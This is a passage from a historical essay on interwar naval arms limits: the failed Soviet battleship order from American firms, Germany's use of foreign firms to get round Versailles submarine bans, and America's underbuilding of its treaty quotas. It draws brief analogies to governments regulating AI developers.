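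Carp was also part of the problem. In January 1938 Henry Sutphen, vice president of the submarine builder Electric Boat, told Green that he had refused to sell submarines to Carp and that no shipbuilder trusted Carp enough to sign a contract. Sutphen thought the battleship deal would have gone through easily if the Soviet government had used Amtorg, its regular trading company in New York, or a well-known American.

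A few weeks later, a director of Amtorg gave Green a different explanation. He had the impression from Bethlehem, the naval architect William Francis Gibbs and the Sperry Gyroscope Company that they could not get a definite answer about government policy, especially from the Navy. Green replied that the policy was perfectly clear. He thought the firms lacked the confidence to sign contracts that would cost enormous sums and take at least two or three years to carry out. The two explanations are compatible, because a company considering a three-year commitment would want to know whether the Navy would still have no objection in the third year.

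### The 60,000-ton design

Gibbs, of the New York firm Gibbs and Cox, had been the most careful of them. When Soviet agents approached him in August 1937, he said he would not design a battleship for a foreign government unless his own government wanted him to. He then received what he took to be a hint that it favoured the work, and he went ahead. Yost recorded this account in *Memorandum by the Assistant Chief of the Office of Arms and Munitions* in the spring of 1938. By then Gibbs had shown the finished plan to Charles Edison, the assistant secretary of the Navy, and discussed it with President Roosevelt.

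Nobody had told Admiral Leahy about a plan, so when Yost's inquiry reached him, he had to ask Edison whether one existed. Leahy then said that the Navy had no objection in principle to selling a battleship design to the Soviet Union, but that no competent officer had yet checked this one for military secrets. Yost noted "considerable crossing of wires" in the Navy Department.

When Leahy did see the plans, they impressed him. He told Green that the ship would displace about 60,000 tons and be nearly twice as big as any warship afloat. He was exaggerating, since the Washington treaty had listed the British battlecruiser *Hood* at 41,200 tons, but no navy had a ship close to 60,000 tons. Leahy also pointed out that in an emergency the US Navy might find it useful to take over the ship before it was finished. Article XVII of the Washington treaty would have prevented the Navy from using the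 ship in a war, but the treaty had expired at the end of 1936.

Gibbs still would not sign. He gave Green three reasons: no one had told him officially and plainly enough that the sale was consistent with government policy, some junior naval officers opposed it and might make trouble for him and the shipbuilders, and a remark by Roosevelt suggested the Navy might want the plans for itself. He had just come from Leahy's office, where he had tried to get the admiral to say that the ship would be of positive benefit to the United States, but Leahy had declined.

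Green also declined, because he did not think a government officer could properly urge a citizen to enter a particular commercial transaction. Instead, he said Gibbs could send the plans to the State Department, which would pass them to the Navy to check for secrets. In his covering letter, Gibbs could ask whether the government had any objection at all and whether it wanted the plans.

### The question of treaty limits

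The 1936 treaty limited battleships to 35,000 tons, so the United States would have broken it if an American yard had built a 60,000-ton battleship for the Soviet Union. Leahy told Green that he saw no reason to forbid a ship of that size, but that the decision belonged to the State Department, which was then discussing maximum battleship tonnage with other governments.

The treaty let its members exceed its limits if a country outside it did so first, and the members suspected Japan of building larger battleships. The State Department's *Protocol signed June 30, 1938* lists the messages that passed between Washington, London and Paris from February. On 30 June the three governments signed a protocol that raised the limit to 45,000 tons.

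Meanwhile the State and Navy Departments had written jointly to Roosevelt for decisions on the Soviet ship, and Stalin had asked the American ambassador in Moscow about it. On 17 June 1938 the State Department sent the government's decisions by letter to Gibbs and Cox and to the Soviet ambassador. The Index shows that both letters dealt with the treaty limits. According to Warshipsresearch (2011), a naval history blog, the government had no objection to a ship of 45,000 tons with 16-inch guns. If so, officials had cleared the Soviet ship at the size that the three governments would formally adopt thirteen days later.

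The treaty seems to have made a difference here, since the Soviet Union was not a party to it and wanted a bigger ship than it allowed, and the American navy would have been content with 60,000 tons. But governments could raise the limit that applied to a private American yard when they thought a rival had exceeded it.

### Destroyers, and the end of the project

The Soviet government still wanted changes to the plans after the letters of June 1938, which should have settled the matter. Early in 1939 Carp promised Green a revised version within two weeks. Carp still had no source of guns or the fire-control equipment that aims them. Congress was considering a bill to help other American republics build up their navies, and Carp asked whether it could cover "friendly nations" instead, so that the Soviet Union could buy the equipment from the American government. Green told him there was no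 chance.

At about the same time, a Soviet naval mission of eight officers sailed for New York, and Gibbs began to plan destroyers for them too. According to Green, Edison had assured Gibbs that the terms of the June letter also applied to destroyers. But in May 1939 the Navy's experts objected to releasing Gibbs's destroyer plans because the boilers, electrical system, guns, torpedo tubes, fire control and ammunition were all based on confidential Navy work. *The Secretary of State to Gibbs and Cox, Inc* (State Department, 1939) also set out their conditions, which were that Gibbs use nothing confidential the Navy had issued since its original 1933 specifications for the *Mahan* class, and that the Soviet ships carry older types of gun.

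Roosevelt then intervened, signing a memorandum after a long discussion with Edison. On 1 July the Navy issued more favourable decisions based on that memorandum. According to a note to Green's July memorandum, the naval advisers thought the Soviet Union could now get destroyers of "modern and efficient design".

Two months later war broke out in Europe. In late September the Navy wrote that its policy had not changed, and that until then it had commented on the project only where military secrets were involved. But it added that its own programme and the Maritime Commission's orders for merchant ships would tax the country's shipyards to the utmost. Officials had still not refused permission, but that autumn the State Department passed on the Navy's warning to Gibbs and Cox and told the firm there was serious doubt that anyone could build the Soviet ships at that time.

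In November Gibbs telephoned Green to ask whether he could send the Soviet representatives a copy of the department's latest letter, and Green had no objection. According to Green's note, Gibbs said he now wanted only "to give the project a decent burial". On 28 November, after three years of negotiation that had not produced a contract for any ship, Gibbs's firm sent the letter's text to the Soviet naval mission and Amtorg.

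### Permission without direction

Roosevelt favoured the sale, and both departments said repeatedly that they had no objection, but this was not enough to get a ship built. Gibbs and the shipbuilders wanted someone in authority to ask them to do the work, so that the government would share responsibility if the contract went wrong. Officials would only tell them they were free to do it. The firms also sold to the US Navy, and probably few of them wanted to annoy its officers for one Soviet order.

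Some of those officers may have been working against the President's policy. In December 1937 Ferris accused them of obstruction and told Green that Edison was about to call a conference to stop it, but Leahy had heard of no such meeting. The following spring Green suggested that the companies and both departments meet to clear up what he regarded as exaggeration and misunderstanding. Carp, who was in Paris, told his staff not to attend for the moment, and Green dropped the idea. Maddux concludes that presidents need the cooperation of subordinates to carry out their policies. In this case, subordinates could do a good deal of damage by discouraging nervous businessmen.

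The episode is more encouraging for a government that only wants to promise restraint. A treaty limit requires the state to prevent certain ships from being built, and the American government could have prevented this one by withholding an export licence, declaring the plans secret or refusing to supply the guns. It did not need to own the yard or the ship, or to order a company to do anything.

But much of this power came from the nature of battleships. Bethlehem could not build one without armour expertise and 16-inch guns that only the Navy could provide, so the Navy could block the project by declining to take part. A private firm that could buy everything it needed on the open market would not have needed the Navy's cooperation. To stop that firm, the government would have needed an explicit legal power like the one Amery requested in 1922, or control over something else the firm could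 not do without. Governments that want to limit AI developers are in a similar position. Their most likely substitutes for the Navy's guns are advanced chips and export controls on the models.

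## How did Germany use foreign firms to escape its naval limits?

On 7 July 1922 Captain Elliot, the member for Lanark, warned the House of Commons that German engineers might set up in business in Spain. According to Hansard, he imagined them building oversized warships there for a South American republic, and he thought Soviet Russia might find the same trade profitable. Two weeks later three German shipbuilders founded a company to design submarines for foreign yards, one of which would be in Spain. Elliot had foreseen the method, but he was thinking of Latin American customers, and the German navy gained the most from it.

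### What Versailles banned

The Treaty of Versailles, which the Allies imposed on Germany in 1919, was much harsher than the Washington treaty. According to the Office of the Historian's *Section II.—Naval clauses (Art. 181 to 197)*, Germany could keep six battleships, six light cruisers, 12 destroyers and 12 torpedo boats in commission, and a navy of no more than 15,000 men. New armoured ships could not exceed 10,000 tons, light cruisers 6,000 tons or destroyers 800 tons. Article 191 banned submarines, even for commercial use.

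The treaty also restricted the arms industry. Article 168, in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Part V. Military, Naval and Air Clauses* (1919), allowed companies to make arms only in Allied-approved factories. All other establishments for making, storing or designing them had to close. Article 170 barred Germany from importing war material or making it for export. A yard that had depended on building warships therefore lost its foreign customers as well as most of its orders at home.

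Article 190 forbade "Germany" to construct or acquire warships other than permitted replacements, so even a submarine that the German navy ordered for itself from a Spanish yard would probably have broken the treaty. Article 191 banned the construction or acquisition of submarines "in Germany". Neither article clearly covered a submarine that a Dutch yard built for Turkey from a German company's drawings.

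The Allies' draft of May 1919 banned the "construction and acquisition" of submarines. They changed "and" to "or", presumably so that nobody could argue that the article banned only the two together, but they left "in Germany" unchanged. The fuller wording of the Washington treaty, which covered ships constructed by, for or within the jurisdiction of a party, would not have applied to the Turkish order either.

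### A Dutch company with German engineers

The new company was the Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw (IvS), Dutch for "engineering office for shipbuilding". Its founders were AG Vulcan, AG Weser and the Germaniawerft in Kiel, which belonged to the arms maker Krupp. Hans Techel, who had run submarine design at the Germaniawerft, became its technical director.

For its first three years IvS worked from the Germaniawerft while it settled legal difficulties with the Dutch government. Its staff of eleven moved to The Hague in 1925, but the founders' offices in Germany kept doing much of the design work. On a plain reading this broke Article 168, since the Allies had almost certainly not approved those offices to design submarines, but the Dutch address made the work look legal.

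The German navy subsidised IvS from secret funds. Foreign navies then ordered modern submarines, and local yards built them to the company's plans. Turkey was the first customer, ordering two boats of about 500 tons based on a German design from the First World War. Fijenoord, a yard in Rotterdam, launched both in early 1927. Finland later ordered boats too. These customers' payments helped keep a German design team together.

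The contracts also let IvS employees help choose and train crews and test the boats at sea. Many of these employees had served in the German navy or still did, so the navy could learn how its future submarines handled before it had any. This part of the scheme conflicted with Article 179, in which Germany had agreed to take measures to stop its nationals from going abroad to give naval instruction.

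The main submarines that came out of the arrangement were these:

| Submarines | Yard | Launched | Navy that received them | German class that followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Birinci İnönü*, *İkinci İnönü* | Fijenoord, Rotterdam | 1927 | Turkey | None directly |
| *Vetehinen* and two sisters | Crichton-Vulcan, Turku | 1930–31 | Finland | Type VII |
| *Saukko* | Sandviken, Helsinki | 1930 | Finland | None directly |
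| E-1 | Echevarrieta y Larrinaga, Cádiz | 1930 | Turkey, after Spain lost interest | Type I |
| *Vesikko* | Crichton-Vulcan, Turku | 1933 | Finland | Type II |

### From Cádiz and Turku to Kiel

The Spanish boat resulted from a deal that German naval officers made with the industrialist Horacio Echevarrieta on a visit to Spain in the mid-1920s. One of the officers was Wilhelm Canaris, who later headed German military intelligence. The government of the dictator Miguel Primo de Rivera was interested in the design for its own navy. Echevarrieta's yard in Cádiz launched the submarine on 22 October 1930 and tested it early in 1931. It carried a builder's label, E-1, because no navy had yet taken it.

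That spring Spain became a republic, and the new government preferred American designs. Echevarrieta went to prison over his connection with the uprising of October 1934, which ended the Spanish navy's remaining interest. Turkey bought E-1 in 1935 and renamed it *Gür*. By then the Germans had learned what they needed from it. Their ocean-going Type I submarine was 72.39 metres long, one centimetre longer than E-1, and had almost the same beam. Germany built only two, but it drew on the design for later classes. Soviet engineers had also attended E-1's trials, and the Soviet navy developed its S class from it.

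*Vesikko* was much smaller. Crichton-Vulcan laid it down in March 1931 as yard number CV 707 and launched it in May 1933. The Finnish navy took it into service in January 1936. The German Type IIA had the same length (40.90 metres) and surface displacement (254 tonnes). Germany built 50 Type II boats, mostly for coastal work and training.

Erich Raeder, who commanded the German navy from 1928 to 1943, defended this work by saying that the navy had always meant to comply with the wording of the Treaty of Versailles while gaining some advantages. In an interrogation that prosecutors read to the International Military Tribunal (1945) at Nuremberg, he said it had developed submarines "not in Germany and not in the Navy, but in Holland", as well as in Spain and Finland. Germany built its own submarines only much later, when it was negotiating with Britain over the size of its fleet.

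Germany began building submarines at home before Britain agreed to let it have them. Under the agreement of 18 June 1935, Germany could have a fleet 35 per cent as large as Britain's, and up to 45 per cent in submarines. The German navy commissioned its first Type II, U-1, on 29 June, too soon for construction to have begun after the agreement. The navy had been secretly collecting parts in Kiel. It had also opened a disguised school for submarine crews, which a contents list in the Nuremberg Trials Project dates to 1932. Foreign yards had let the navy put off openly breaking the limits at home until it had a tested design and a British government willing to accept the result.

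### Krupp, Bofors and other foreign holdings

Krupp developed guns abroad in a similar way, through a shareholding in the Swedish arms maker Bofors. In the early 1920s, Krupp gave Bofors patents and licences that it could no longer exploit freely at home, in exchange for shares. By the middle of the decade it held roughly a third of the company. Krupp engineers worked on new artillery at Bofors, and Germany's 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun is usually traced to their time there.

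Both channels contributed to two coastal defence ships for the Finnish navy. IvS designed the ships, Crichton-Vulcan built them in Finland, and Bofors supplied the main guns. Krupp had a stake in both IvS and Bofors, although the ships were not built in a German yard and did not sail under a German flag.

British companies had been investing in foreign arms works for decades, so none of this would have seemed unusual to a banker or a naval attaché. In 1907 Vickers and Armstrong Whitworth joined a Japanese mining company to found the Japan Steel Works, which made heavy guns. The two British companies together took half the shares. Before the First World War they also held much of the Whitehead torpedo works at Fiume, then in Austria-Hungary. During the war, the Fiume works supplied a navy that was fighting Britain.

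In Spain, Vickers, Armstrong Whitworth and John Brown had helped to found the Sociedad Española de Construcción Naval in 1908, taking a large minority stake. The company ran the state's dockyards at Ferrol and Cartagena, and completed the battleship *Jaime I* in 1921, the year before Elliot's speech. British engineers had therefore already taught Spain to build capital ships, and it hardly needed German ones to do so. In 1927 Argentina bought two destroyers that the company had been building for Spain at Cartagena. They were well within the Washington limits, but they came from a country outside the treaty and went to a South American republic, much as Elliot had imagined.

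The British licence covered only work done in Britain, so it did not apply to these yards. The British companies went abroad for ordinary commercial reasons. Spain and Japan wanted arms works on their own soil, and a foreign company that helped build them could earn fees and dividends. IvS used the same corporate form to help Germany escape its naval limits. A share register might show that German shipbuilders owned a design office in The Hague, but not that the German navy was paying part of the bills.

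### The Lohmann affair

Much of the navy's secret money passed through Captain Walter Lohmann, the head of its transport department, who took charge of the secret funds in early 1923. The money reportedly came mainly from illegally selling ships and submarines that Germany was supposed to scrap under Versailles, which brought in about 100 million gold marks. The cabinet added 12 million, without telling parliament, for the navy's part in resisting the French occupation of the Ruhr.

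Lohmann spent some of this on submarine development, fast motorboats and aircraft companies. He also bought property, a bank and a bacon business that he hoped would take British customers from the Danes. From 1924 he put large sums into Phoebus, a film company, partly for profit and partly because its foreign offices might provide cover for agents. To keep the company in business, he arranged loans and signed guarantees in the state's name.

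Phoebus failed in August 1927. Kurt Wenkel, a business journalist at the *Berliner Tageblatt*, had wondered how the company had lasted so long, and on 8 and 9 August he published details of Lohmann's investments. The government threatened to prosecute for treason and presented the affair as a subordinate's folly. The defence minister, Otto Gessler, resigned in January 1928. That month, Chancellor Wilhelm Marx told parliament that subsidies to Phoebus had exhausted the secret funds, at a cost of £300,000, and that minor officials had acted without Gessler's knowledge, according to *German Ministry* (1928) in the Manawatu Standard, a New Zealand newspaper.

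£300,000 was then worth about 6 million marks, but parliament later approved 26 million to settle the affair. The smaller figure may cover only the film subsidies, but it also suited the government, which wanted people to talk about films. Ernst Schneller, a Communist deputy, asked detailed questions about secret armaments and got no useful answer. Lohmann lost his post and part of his pension but never stood trial, since that might have exposed what the rest of the money had bought.

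The navy continued the programme after the Lohmann scandal. According to a naval history quoted before the International Military Tribunal, it closed the projects it could not defend and carried on with others, using "Black Funds" and a "Special Budget" (the book's terms). Officials also began to audit the spending in secret, so in that sense the scandal improved the management of the evasion.

### Private firms or the state?

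One could blame private companies for the failure of the submarine ban. The founders of IvS were private, and they had their own reasons to keep their designers busy. But IvS also gave the German navy an address abroad and a way to deny involvement. As a company, it could register in the Netherlands, open an office and sign contracts with foreign yards. If the navy had opened a submarine design bureau in The Hague under its own name, it would have needed Dutch consent and provoked an Allied protest.

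The money and purpose behind the submarine work abroad came largely from the German navy. The best evidence is E-1, a 650-ton submarine built without a firm buyer, which a yard with only commercial motives would be unlikely to do. *The fight of the Navy against Versailles 1919*, a secret history that Schuessler (1937) compiled for the naval high command, calls the work in Spain "the first post war U-boat construction of the German Navy", according to the contents list in the Nuremberg Trials Project. That description is hard to reconcile with Raeder's claim that the submarines had been developed outside the navy.

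Public ownership did not prevent evasion either, because a government that owns its shipyards can hide a ship in one without persuading shareholders. When the navy was ready to build submarines at home, it ordered the first six from Deutsche Werke in Kiel, which the German state owned. The German army also tested banned weapons and trained men in Soviet Russia, where the state had taken over industry and no private host was involved.

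The navy and the government shared responsibility to different degrees over time. Schuessler's history divides the navy's resistance to the treaty into four periods. Until 1923, the navy took defensive actions such as saving coastal guns from destruction. From 1923 to 1927, according to the chapter title in the record of the International Military Tribunal, it armed "behind the back of the Reich Government and of the legislative body". From 1928, it had the government's tacit approval but still hid its rearmament from parliament. After Hitler took power in 1933, the government ran the programme itself. Schuessler writes that the special budget then grew greatly, partly through credits meant for creating jobs, and that the body that had inspected the secret spending no longer took part.

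Schuessler had reason to flatter the officers of the early years, whom the preface praises for risking their positions. He was probably also the Schuessler who ran the navy's budget department until 1934, which would make him a participant. And the cabinet's 12 million marks in 1923 suggest that ministers knew more than the chapter title implies. Even so, if he is broadly right, ownership of the shipyards mattered less than who could see the navy's money. Closer state control could have helped or hindered the evasion. Giving the naval command more power would have made it easier, as it did after 1933, while giving parliament more power over the navy's accounts might have exposed it by 1925.

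### What inspectors and host governments could have done

According to the text of Article 203 in the Mazal Library, the Allied control commissions in Germany supervised only those treaty clauses that had a time limit. Their job therefore covered the handover of Germany's submarines and the breaking up of unfinished ones, but not the permanent ban on new submarines. Schuessler's contents list dates the end of the commissions' activities to 31 January 1927, two days after the Rotterdam yard launched the first Turkish boat and before E-1 and *Vesikko* were built.

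After the inspectors left, Article 213 still allowed the Council of the League of Nations to order an investigation in Germany by majority vote. The Council never ordered one, and the article gave it no right to search a shipyard in Cádiz or Turku.

It is unclear how much the Allied governments knew. They could not have missed the boats, since Dutch newspapers wrote about the Turkish order in June 1927. That August, German newspapers reported that a naval captain had been handling large secret funds. The Allies had less chance of proving that those funds had paid for the boats. Suspicion was common, however. Elliot told the Commons in 1922 that the French already believed in hidden arms depots and secret factories, even with a commission sitting in Germany. He wanted Britain to open its own dockyards to inspectors so that it could later ask the same of former enemies.

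The host governments knew more and had less reason to object. Spain had received the German officers, Finland was buying the submarines, and the Dutch government had dealt with the legal status of IvS before the office opened. None of the three was a party to the Treaty of Versailles. The Allies had promised in Article 179 not to hire Germans as naval instructors, but this did not bind Finland, Spain or Turkey.

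A Dutch copy of the British licensing law would not have stopped IvS, because that law only enforced the Washington treaty, and a 500-ton submarine for Turkey was far below the treaty's limits. The Netherlands would have needed a law that covered designs and technical services as well as hulls. Officials would also have needed the power to find out who financed a company and to refuse permission for work that helped another country break its own treaty. A government trying to stop an AI developer from using a data centre abroad would depend on similar powers in the host country.

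In the mid-1930s, after a political row over Krupp's influence at Bofors, Sweden passed a law to keep foreign owners out of its arms industry, and Krupp sold its shares. By then Germany was rearming openly, and Krupp could make its guns in Essen.

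## Why did the United States build fewer ships than its treaties allowed?

The American navy stayed below its treaty limits while the German navy was working around its own. At the end of 1933, American warships young enough to count as modern came to about 60 per cent of the tonnage the treaties allowed. The government itself, not private builders, caused the shortfall. The president could not order a ship until Congress had approved it and voted the money, and for most of the period either the president or Congress did not want to pay.

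### From treaty to keel

A president can negotiate a treaty, but two thirds of the senators voting have to consent to it. The Senate approved the London treaty by 58 votes to 9 in July 1930, but Congress still had to authorise each ship in one law and appropriate the money for it in another.

Before 1921, a single bill usually both authorised a ship and funded it. According to an article in *Proceedings* (U.S. Naval Institute, 1938), this process had seven steps and took about four months. After the Budget and Accounting Act of 1921, authorisation alone took eleven steps, and the Navy then had to request the money separately. In all, it had to defend the same ship twice before the Bureau of the Budget and once before each of four congressional committees. Congress had to pass the annual funding bill to keep the Navy running, but it could let an authorisation bill lapse.

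The Navy began building the cruiser *Pensacola* three and a half years after its senior advisory body, the General Board, asked for new cruisers. *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937*, Andrade's 1966 dissertation, gives the best account of the delay. In April 1923 the board urged the government to start 12 cruisers at once and finish them within two years. That December the Navy Department asked Congress for eight. The House approved the bill in May 1924, by 168 votes to 138, and the Senate approved it in June, but one senator's motion to reconsider held it up until December, when President Coolidge tried to delay it again. It became law on 18 December 1924. The Navy laid the *Pensacola*'s keel in October 1926, and by early 1930 it had finished only two of the eight cruisers, both of the *Pensacola* class.

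The main decisions were these:

| Date | Decision | Ships authorised | Money | Keels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 1924 | First cruiser act | 8 cruisers, 6 river gunboats | Later votes | First cruiser October 1926 |
| March 1927 | Annual naval budget | None | Funds to start the last three 1924 cruisers | Later |
| February 1929 | Second cruiser act | 15 cruisers, 1 aircraft carrier | Later votes, up to $17 million a cruiser and $19 million for the carrier | Two cruisers under construction by December 1929, carrier begun in 1931 |
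| July 1929 | Hoover's delay | None | None | Three cruisers postponed |
| Early 1931 | Annual naval budget | None | Funds to start 11 destroyers that Congress had authorised in 1916 | First in September 1932 |
| June 1933 | Public-works programme | 32 ships | $238 million | From late 1933 |
| March 1934 | Annual naval budget | None | $27.3 million to start four of the 1929 cruisers | From 1935 |
| March 1934 | Vinson-Trammell Act | All the ships needed to reach the treaty limits, then about 102 | Later votes | From 1935 |
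| June 1936 | Annual naval budget | None | Conditional funds for two battleships | First in October 1937 |

### Who held up the ships?

The long procedure gave many people a chance to block a new ship, and in the 1920s several of them wanted to. Annual naval spending fell from $816 million in fiscal year 1921 to $340 million in 1924. Some members of Congress also hoped other countries would follow an American example of restraint. Time reported that one committee refused to fund new ships even of the types the Washington treaty left unlimited, because building them would set a bad example.

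Coolidge was inconsistent. In December 1926 he requested no money for the last three of the 1924 cruisers, hoping that a pause would help bring about a new naval agreement. Congress funded them anyway. The conference he wanted met at Geneva in 1927 but failed, mainly because Britain and the United States could not agree on cruisers. He then backed a programme of 71 ships, which Congress cut to 15 cruisers and a carrier because of the cost. Coolidge signed the resulting act on 13 February 1929. According to Papers Past's *Coolidge Disregards Desire Of Congress*, a press report from the following day, he then requested only about half the money congressional leaders wanted to start the ships.

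Herbert Hoover, who became president in March 1929, was more consistently opposed to building warships. On 24 July, as the two governments had arranged, Britain suspended work on two cruisers and cancelled three smaller vessels, and Hoover postponed laying the keels of three American cruisers. That December the secretary of the Navy said the three would wait until after the London conference, according to *American Navy Plans* (National Library of New Zealand).

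Congress authorised no new warships while Hoover was president. In January 1932 Carl Vinson, the new chairman of the House Naval Affairs Committee, proposed 120 ships at a cost of more than $616 million, but during the Depression he could not get the bill to a vote. The Senate passed a similar bill in May, but the House ignored it. The London treaty itself caused some of the delay by making the United States wait to build its last three heavy cruisers. When Congress passed the Vinson-Trammell Act in March 1934, the Navy still had not built six of the fifteen cruisers authorised in 1929.

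Herbert Hoover had refused to count warships as unemployment relief, but Franklin Roosevelt funded them as public works within months of taking office. The National Industrial Recovery Act of 16 June 1933 allowed him to do so, and the same day he set aside $238 million, which both authorised and paid for 32 ships. The House Appropriations Committee later reported that nearly 90 per cent of the Navy's public-works money went on wages. The country had not become richer since Hoover's refusal, but it now had a president who wanted the ships and a Congress willing to give him a large relief fund.

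The Vinson-Trammell Act (U.S. Congress, *An Act To establish the composition of the United States Navy*, 1934) went further in principle. It made the treaty ceilings the official size of the fleet and let the president replace old ships as the treaties permitted, but it provided no money. In his *Statement Regarding the Signing of the Vinson Navy Bill* (1934), Roosevelt said the act was "not a law for the construction of a single additional United States warship" and that carrying it out depended on future Congresses. He was partly trying to calm opponents of naval spending, but he was right about the law. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's 1938 article, the act would have authorised 141 ships by the middle of 1939, and Congress would have funded only 90 of them even if it passed the budget then before it.

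### How far behind was the United States?

Andrade reproduces a count from the *Congressional Record* of the ships that the three largest navies had built since 1922 or had under construction in 1927:

| Type | United States | Britain | Japan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battleships | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Aircraft carriers | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cruisers | 2 | 11 | 12 |
| Destroyers | 0 | 2 | 35 |
| Submarines | 3 | 4 | 30 |

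A later count makes the gap look even wider. *The Decline and Renaissance of the Navy, 1922-1944* (Walsh, 1944) counts the vessels that each country began or funded between the Washington conference and January 1929. Japan had 125, Britain 74 and the United States 11, excluding its river gunboats. Senator David Walsh had spent years campaigning for a larger navy, and he chose a measure that suited his case. It leaves out the huge fleet that the United States had left over from the First World War, which in 1925 included 289 destroyers against Britain's 200 and Japan's 70. Until the London treaty set quotas for smaller warships, the United States could be below quota only in capital ships and carriers.

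By 1933 the wartime ships were wearing out. The treaties let countries replace large surface warships after about 20 years, smaller ones after 16 and submarines after 13. According to U.S. Naval Institute (1966), the treaties allowed the United States 1,186,000 tons at the end of 1933. It had 1,038,660 tons, or 88 per cent, counting every ship, but only 708,550 tons, or 60 per cent, without those past their replacement age. Of its 372 ships, 288 were over age, including almost all the destroyers and submarines. The 60 per cent figure is the better guide to fighting strength, though Vinson exaggerated when he called the old ships "floating coffins", since some could have served for several more years.

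Japan was much closer to its limits than the United States. In February 1932, the Senate Naval Affairs Committee published figures for ships under age, both finished and under construction. American destroyers came to 59 per cent of the 1930 quota, while Japan's came to 104 per cent of its smaller one. Japan could exceed its quota for the time being because the quota applied only from the end of 1936. Britain was in between. During the debate on the Vinson-Trammell Act, Walsh estimated that without new construction the United States would be 102 ships short at the end of 1936, Britain 64 short and Japan at full strength.

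Congress was less to blame for the shortfall than the total in the 1938 article suggests. The article calculated that by mid-1939 the United States would have provided for only 69 per cent of its permitted tonnage. For battleships the figure was just 40 per cent, because most of them had grown old while the treaties forbade anyone to replace them. Without battleships, the total is about 90 per cent.

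### Two battleships, if someone else went first

That ban on new battleships was due to end on 31 December 1936. The Navy wanted money for two of them at once. According to the Evening Star's *Naval Construction* (1936), Roosevelt did not want the United States to be the first country to resume building battleships and proposed a compromise. Congress voted the first money for the two ships on 3 June 1936, but the Navy could use it "only in event that the President determines as a fact" that another signatory of the London treaty had begun replacing its battleships.

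Britain announced on 29 July that it had ordered two battleships, and France laid the keel of the *Jean Bart* on 12 December. Roosevelt (1937) cited both in *Statement by President Roosevelt, January 8, 1937* and told the Navy to go ahead.

Economists would call this condition a commitment device, an arrangement that makes a promise harder to break. The Navy could not have spent the budgeted money if no other country had started a battleship. Foreign governments could read the condition in a published law and check the American slipways.

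Congress had tied shipbuilding to diplomacy before. Papers Past's *The Appropriation Bill* reported that in 1924 the House added a clause letting the president suspend construction of the new cruisers if another naval conference met. The 1934 act renewed the suspension power from the 1929 act but exempted ships already under construction when it passed. Members remembered the half-built battleships given up in 1922 and did not want a president to give up such ships again.

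The battleship condition did little except spare Roosevelt the blame for going first. Britain placed its orders within eight weeks, and the treaty already barred the Navy from laying the keels before January 1937. A later Congress could also have removed the condition. But only a government that pays for its own weapons could have used such a condition. If private investors had financed the battleships, Congress would have had to ban construction until a rival began building, and enforce that ban.

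### Did the shortfall help Japan?

Supporters of a larger navy thought the United States had thrown away its bargaining power. In 1927 some of them argued in Congress that it could negotiate successfully only from a position of strength. The London treaty gives this argument some support. In 1922 Japan had accepted 60 per cent of the American limit for capital ships. In 1930, after eight years of steady building, it obtained 70 per cent for destroyers and smaller cruisers, and equality in submarines. Governments at these conferences tended to set limits close to the fleets they already had, which rewarded those that had built the most.

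They also believed that American weakness encouraged Japan. When the Japanese army attacked in Manchuria in September 1931, the United States protested but did little else. Andrade agrees that it lacked the means to do more, but adds that it also lacked the will and that few naval officers wanted to use force. It is hard to say how much another dozen cruisers would have changed this. The Japanese army had its own reasons for attacking, including a struggle with the civilian government in Tokyo.

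More American ships might also have led to more Japanese ones. Andrade describes Britain's cruiser programme of the mid-1920s as a response to the American bill of 1924, and says that Roosevelt's 1933 programme spurred Japan to announce further construction that July. But rivals showed little interest in copying American restraint. Japan had begun a large programme in 1922 and announced another in January 1933, when the United States was building very little.

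The main reply to the Navy's supporters is that Congress would not have paid for a larger fleet even without the treaties. Andrade therefore considers it partly an "academic" question whether the treaties weakened the Navy. Congress would probably never have completed the 1916 battleship programme, so on this view the United States restrained its rivals by giving up ships it would not have built anyway. Without the treaties, Japan might well have ended up with far more than three battleships for every five American ones. The London treaty even let the United States expand while holding Britain and Japan back.

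The same reasoning seems to apply to naval bases. Under the Washington treaty the United States agreed not to fortify Guam, which many officers considered a serious sacrifice. The restriction lapsed at the end of 1936, but when the Navy asked for $5 million in 1939 just to improve the harbour there, the House refused by 205 votes to 168, as Walsh records.

Andrade has the better argument about the treaties. They limited Japan's battleship fleet, and Congress would not have paid to outbuild Japan without them. The Navy's supporters have a stronger case against Congress than against the treaties. Congress could have funded the cruisers and destroyers that the treaties permitted, and the United States might have got better terms in 1930 if it had.

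### Why a ceiling is easier to promise

The General Board wanted the United States to treat the London quotas as targets. It argued in October 1930 that the treaty's balance of power would fail unless each navy had its listed tonnage. Earlier, when the Senate was approving the treaty, Walsh had proposed a resolution that favoured substantially completing the permitted carriers, destroyers, submarines and large-gun cruisers by the end of 1936. The Senate rejected it by a wide margin, although the treaty's supporters promised on the floor to help build the ships.

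Hoover could not have reliably promised Japan or Britain that the United States would build ships, even if he had wanted to. Each ship needed a new vote on funding, often by a Congress that had not yet been elected. Owning more shipyards would not have helped either. The government had about $2 billion invested in navy yards, yet it did not lay the keel of the cruiser *Brooklyn* at its New York yard until March 1935, six years after Congress had authorised the ship, according to Columbia University's *The New Deal Yard, 1933*. A private company had received the contract for the *Indianapolis*, a cruiser authorised by the same act, in 1929.

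The promise not to exceed the quotas was much safer. The government was the only customer for American battleships, so it could keep that promise by not ordering more than the treaties allowed. To break it, a president would have needed both houses of Congress to authorise a ship that violated the treaties and then vote money for it in public. The proposal would also have had to get through the same committees that made it hard to build even the permitted ships.

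A government could not limit privately funded AI developers by doing nothing. Congress would have to pass a law and then fund inspectors every year. A president who disliked the programme could ask for only half the money, as Coolidge did with the cruisers.

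## Why did the League of Nations fail to supervise or nationalise arms makers?

While the naval powers were limiting the warships they ordered, the League of Nations tried to control makers of all kinds of weapons. In Article 8 of the Covenant, its 1919 founding treaty, members agreed that private arms manufacture was "open to grave objections". According to the text in the India Office's *Arms Traffic Convention*, the League's Council had to advise on preventing the "evil effects" while respecting the needs of members that could not make their own arms. These instructions conflicted because a rule that stopped private firms from selling arms could also cut off supplies to countries without arms factories.

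Negotiators worked on the problem until the late 1930s but never brought a treaty on arms manufacture into force. Few governments wanted to act first. When members of Parliament pressed Prime Minister Lloyd George to take the initiative, he replied that Britain had to act with other powers, according to Hansard.

### The six objections of 1921

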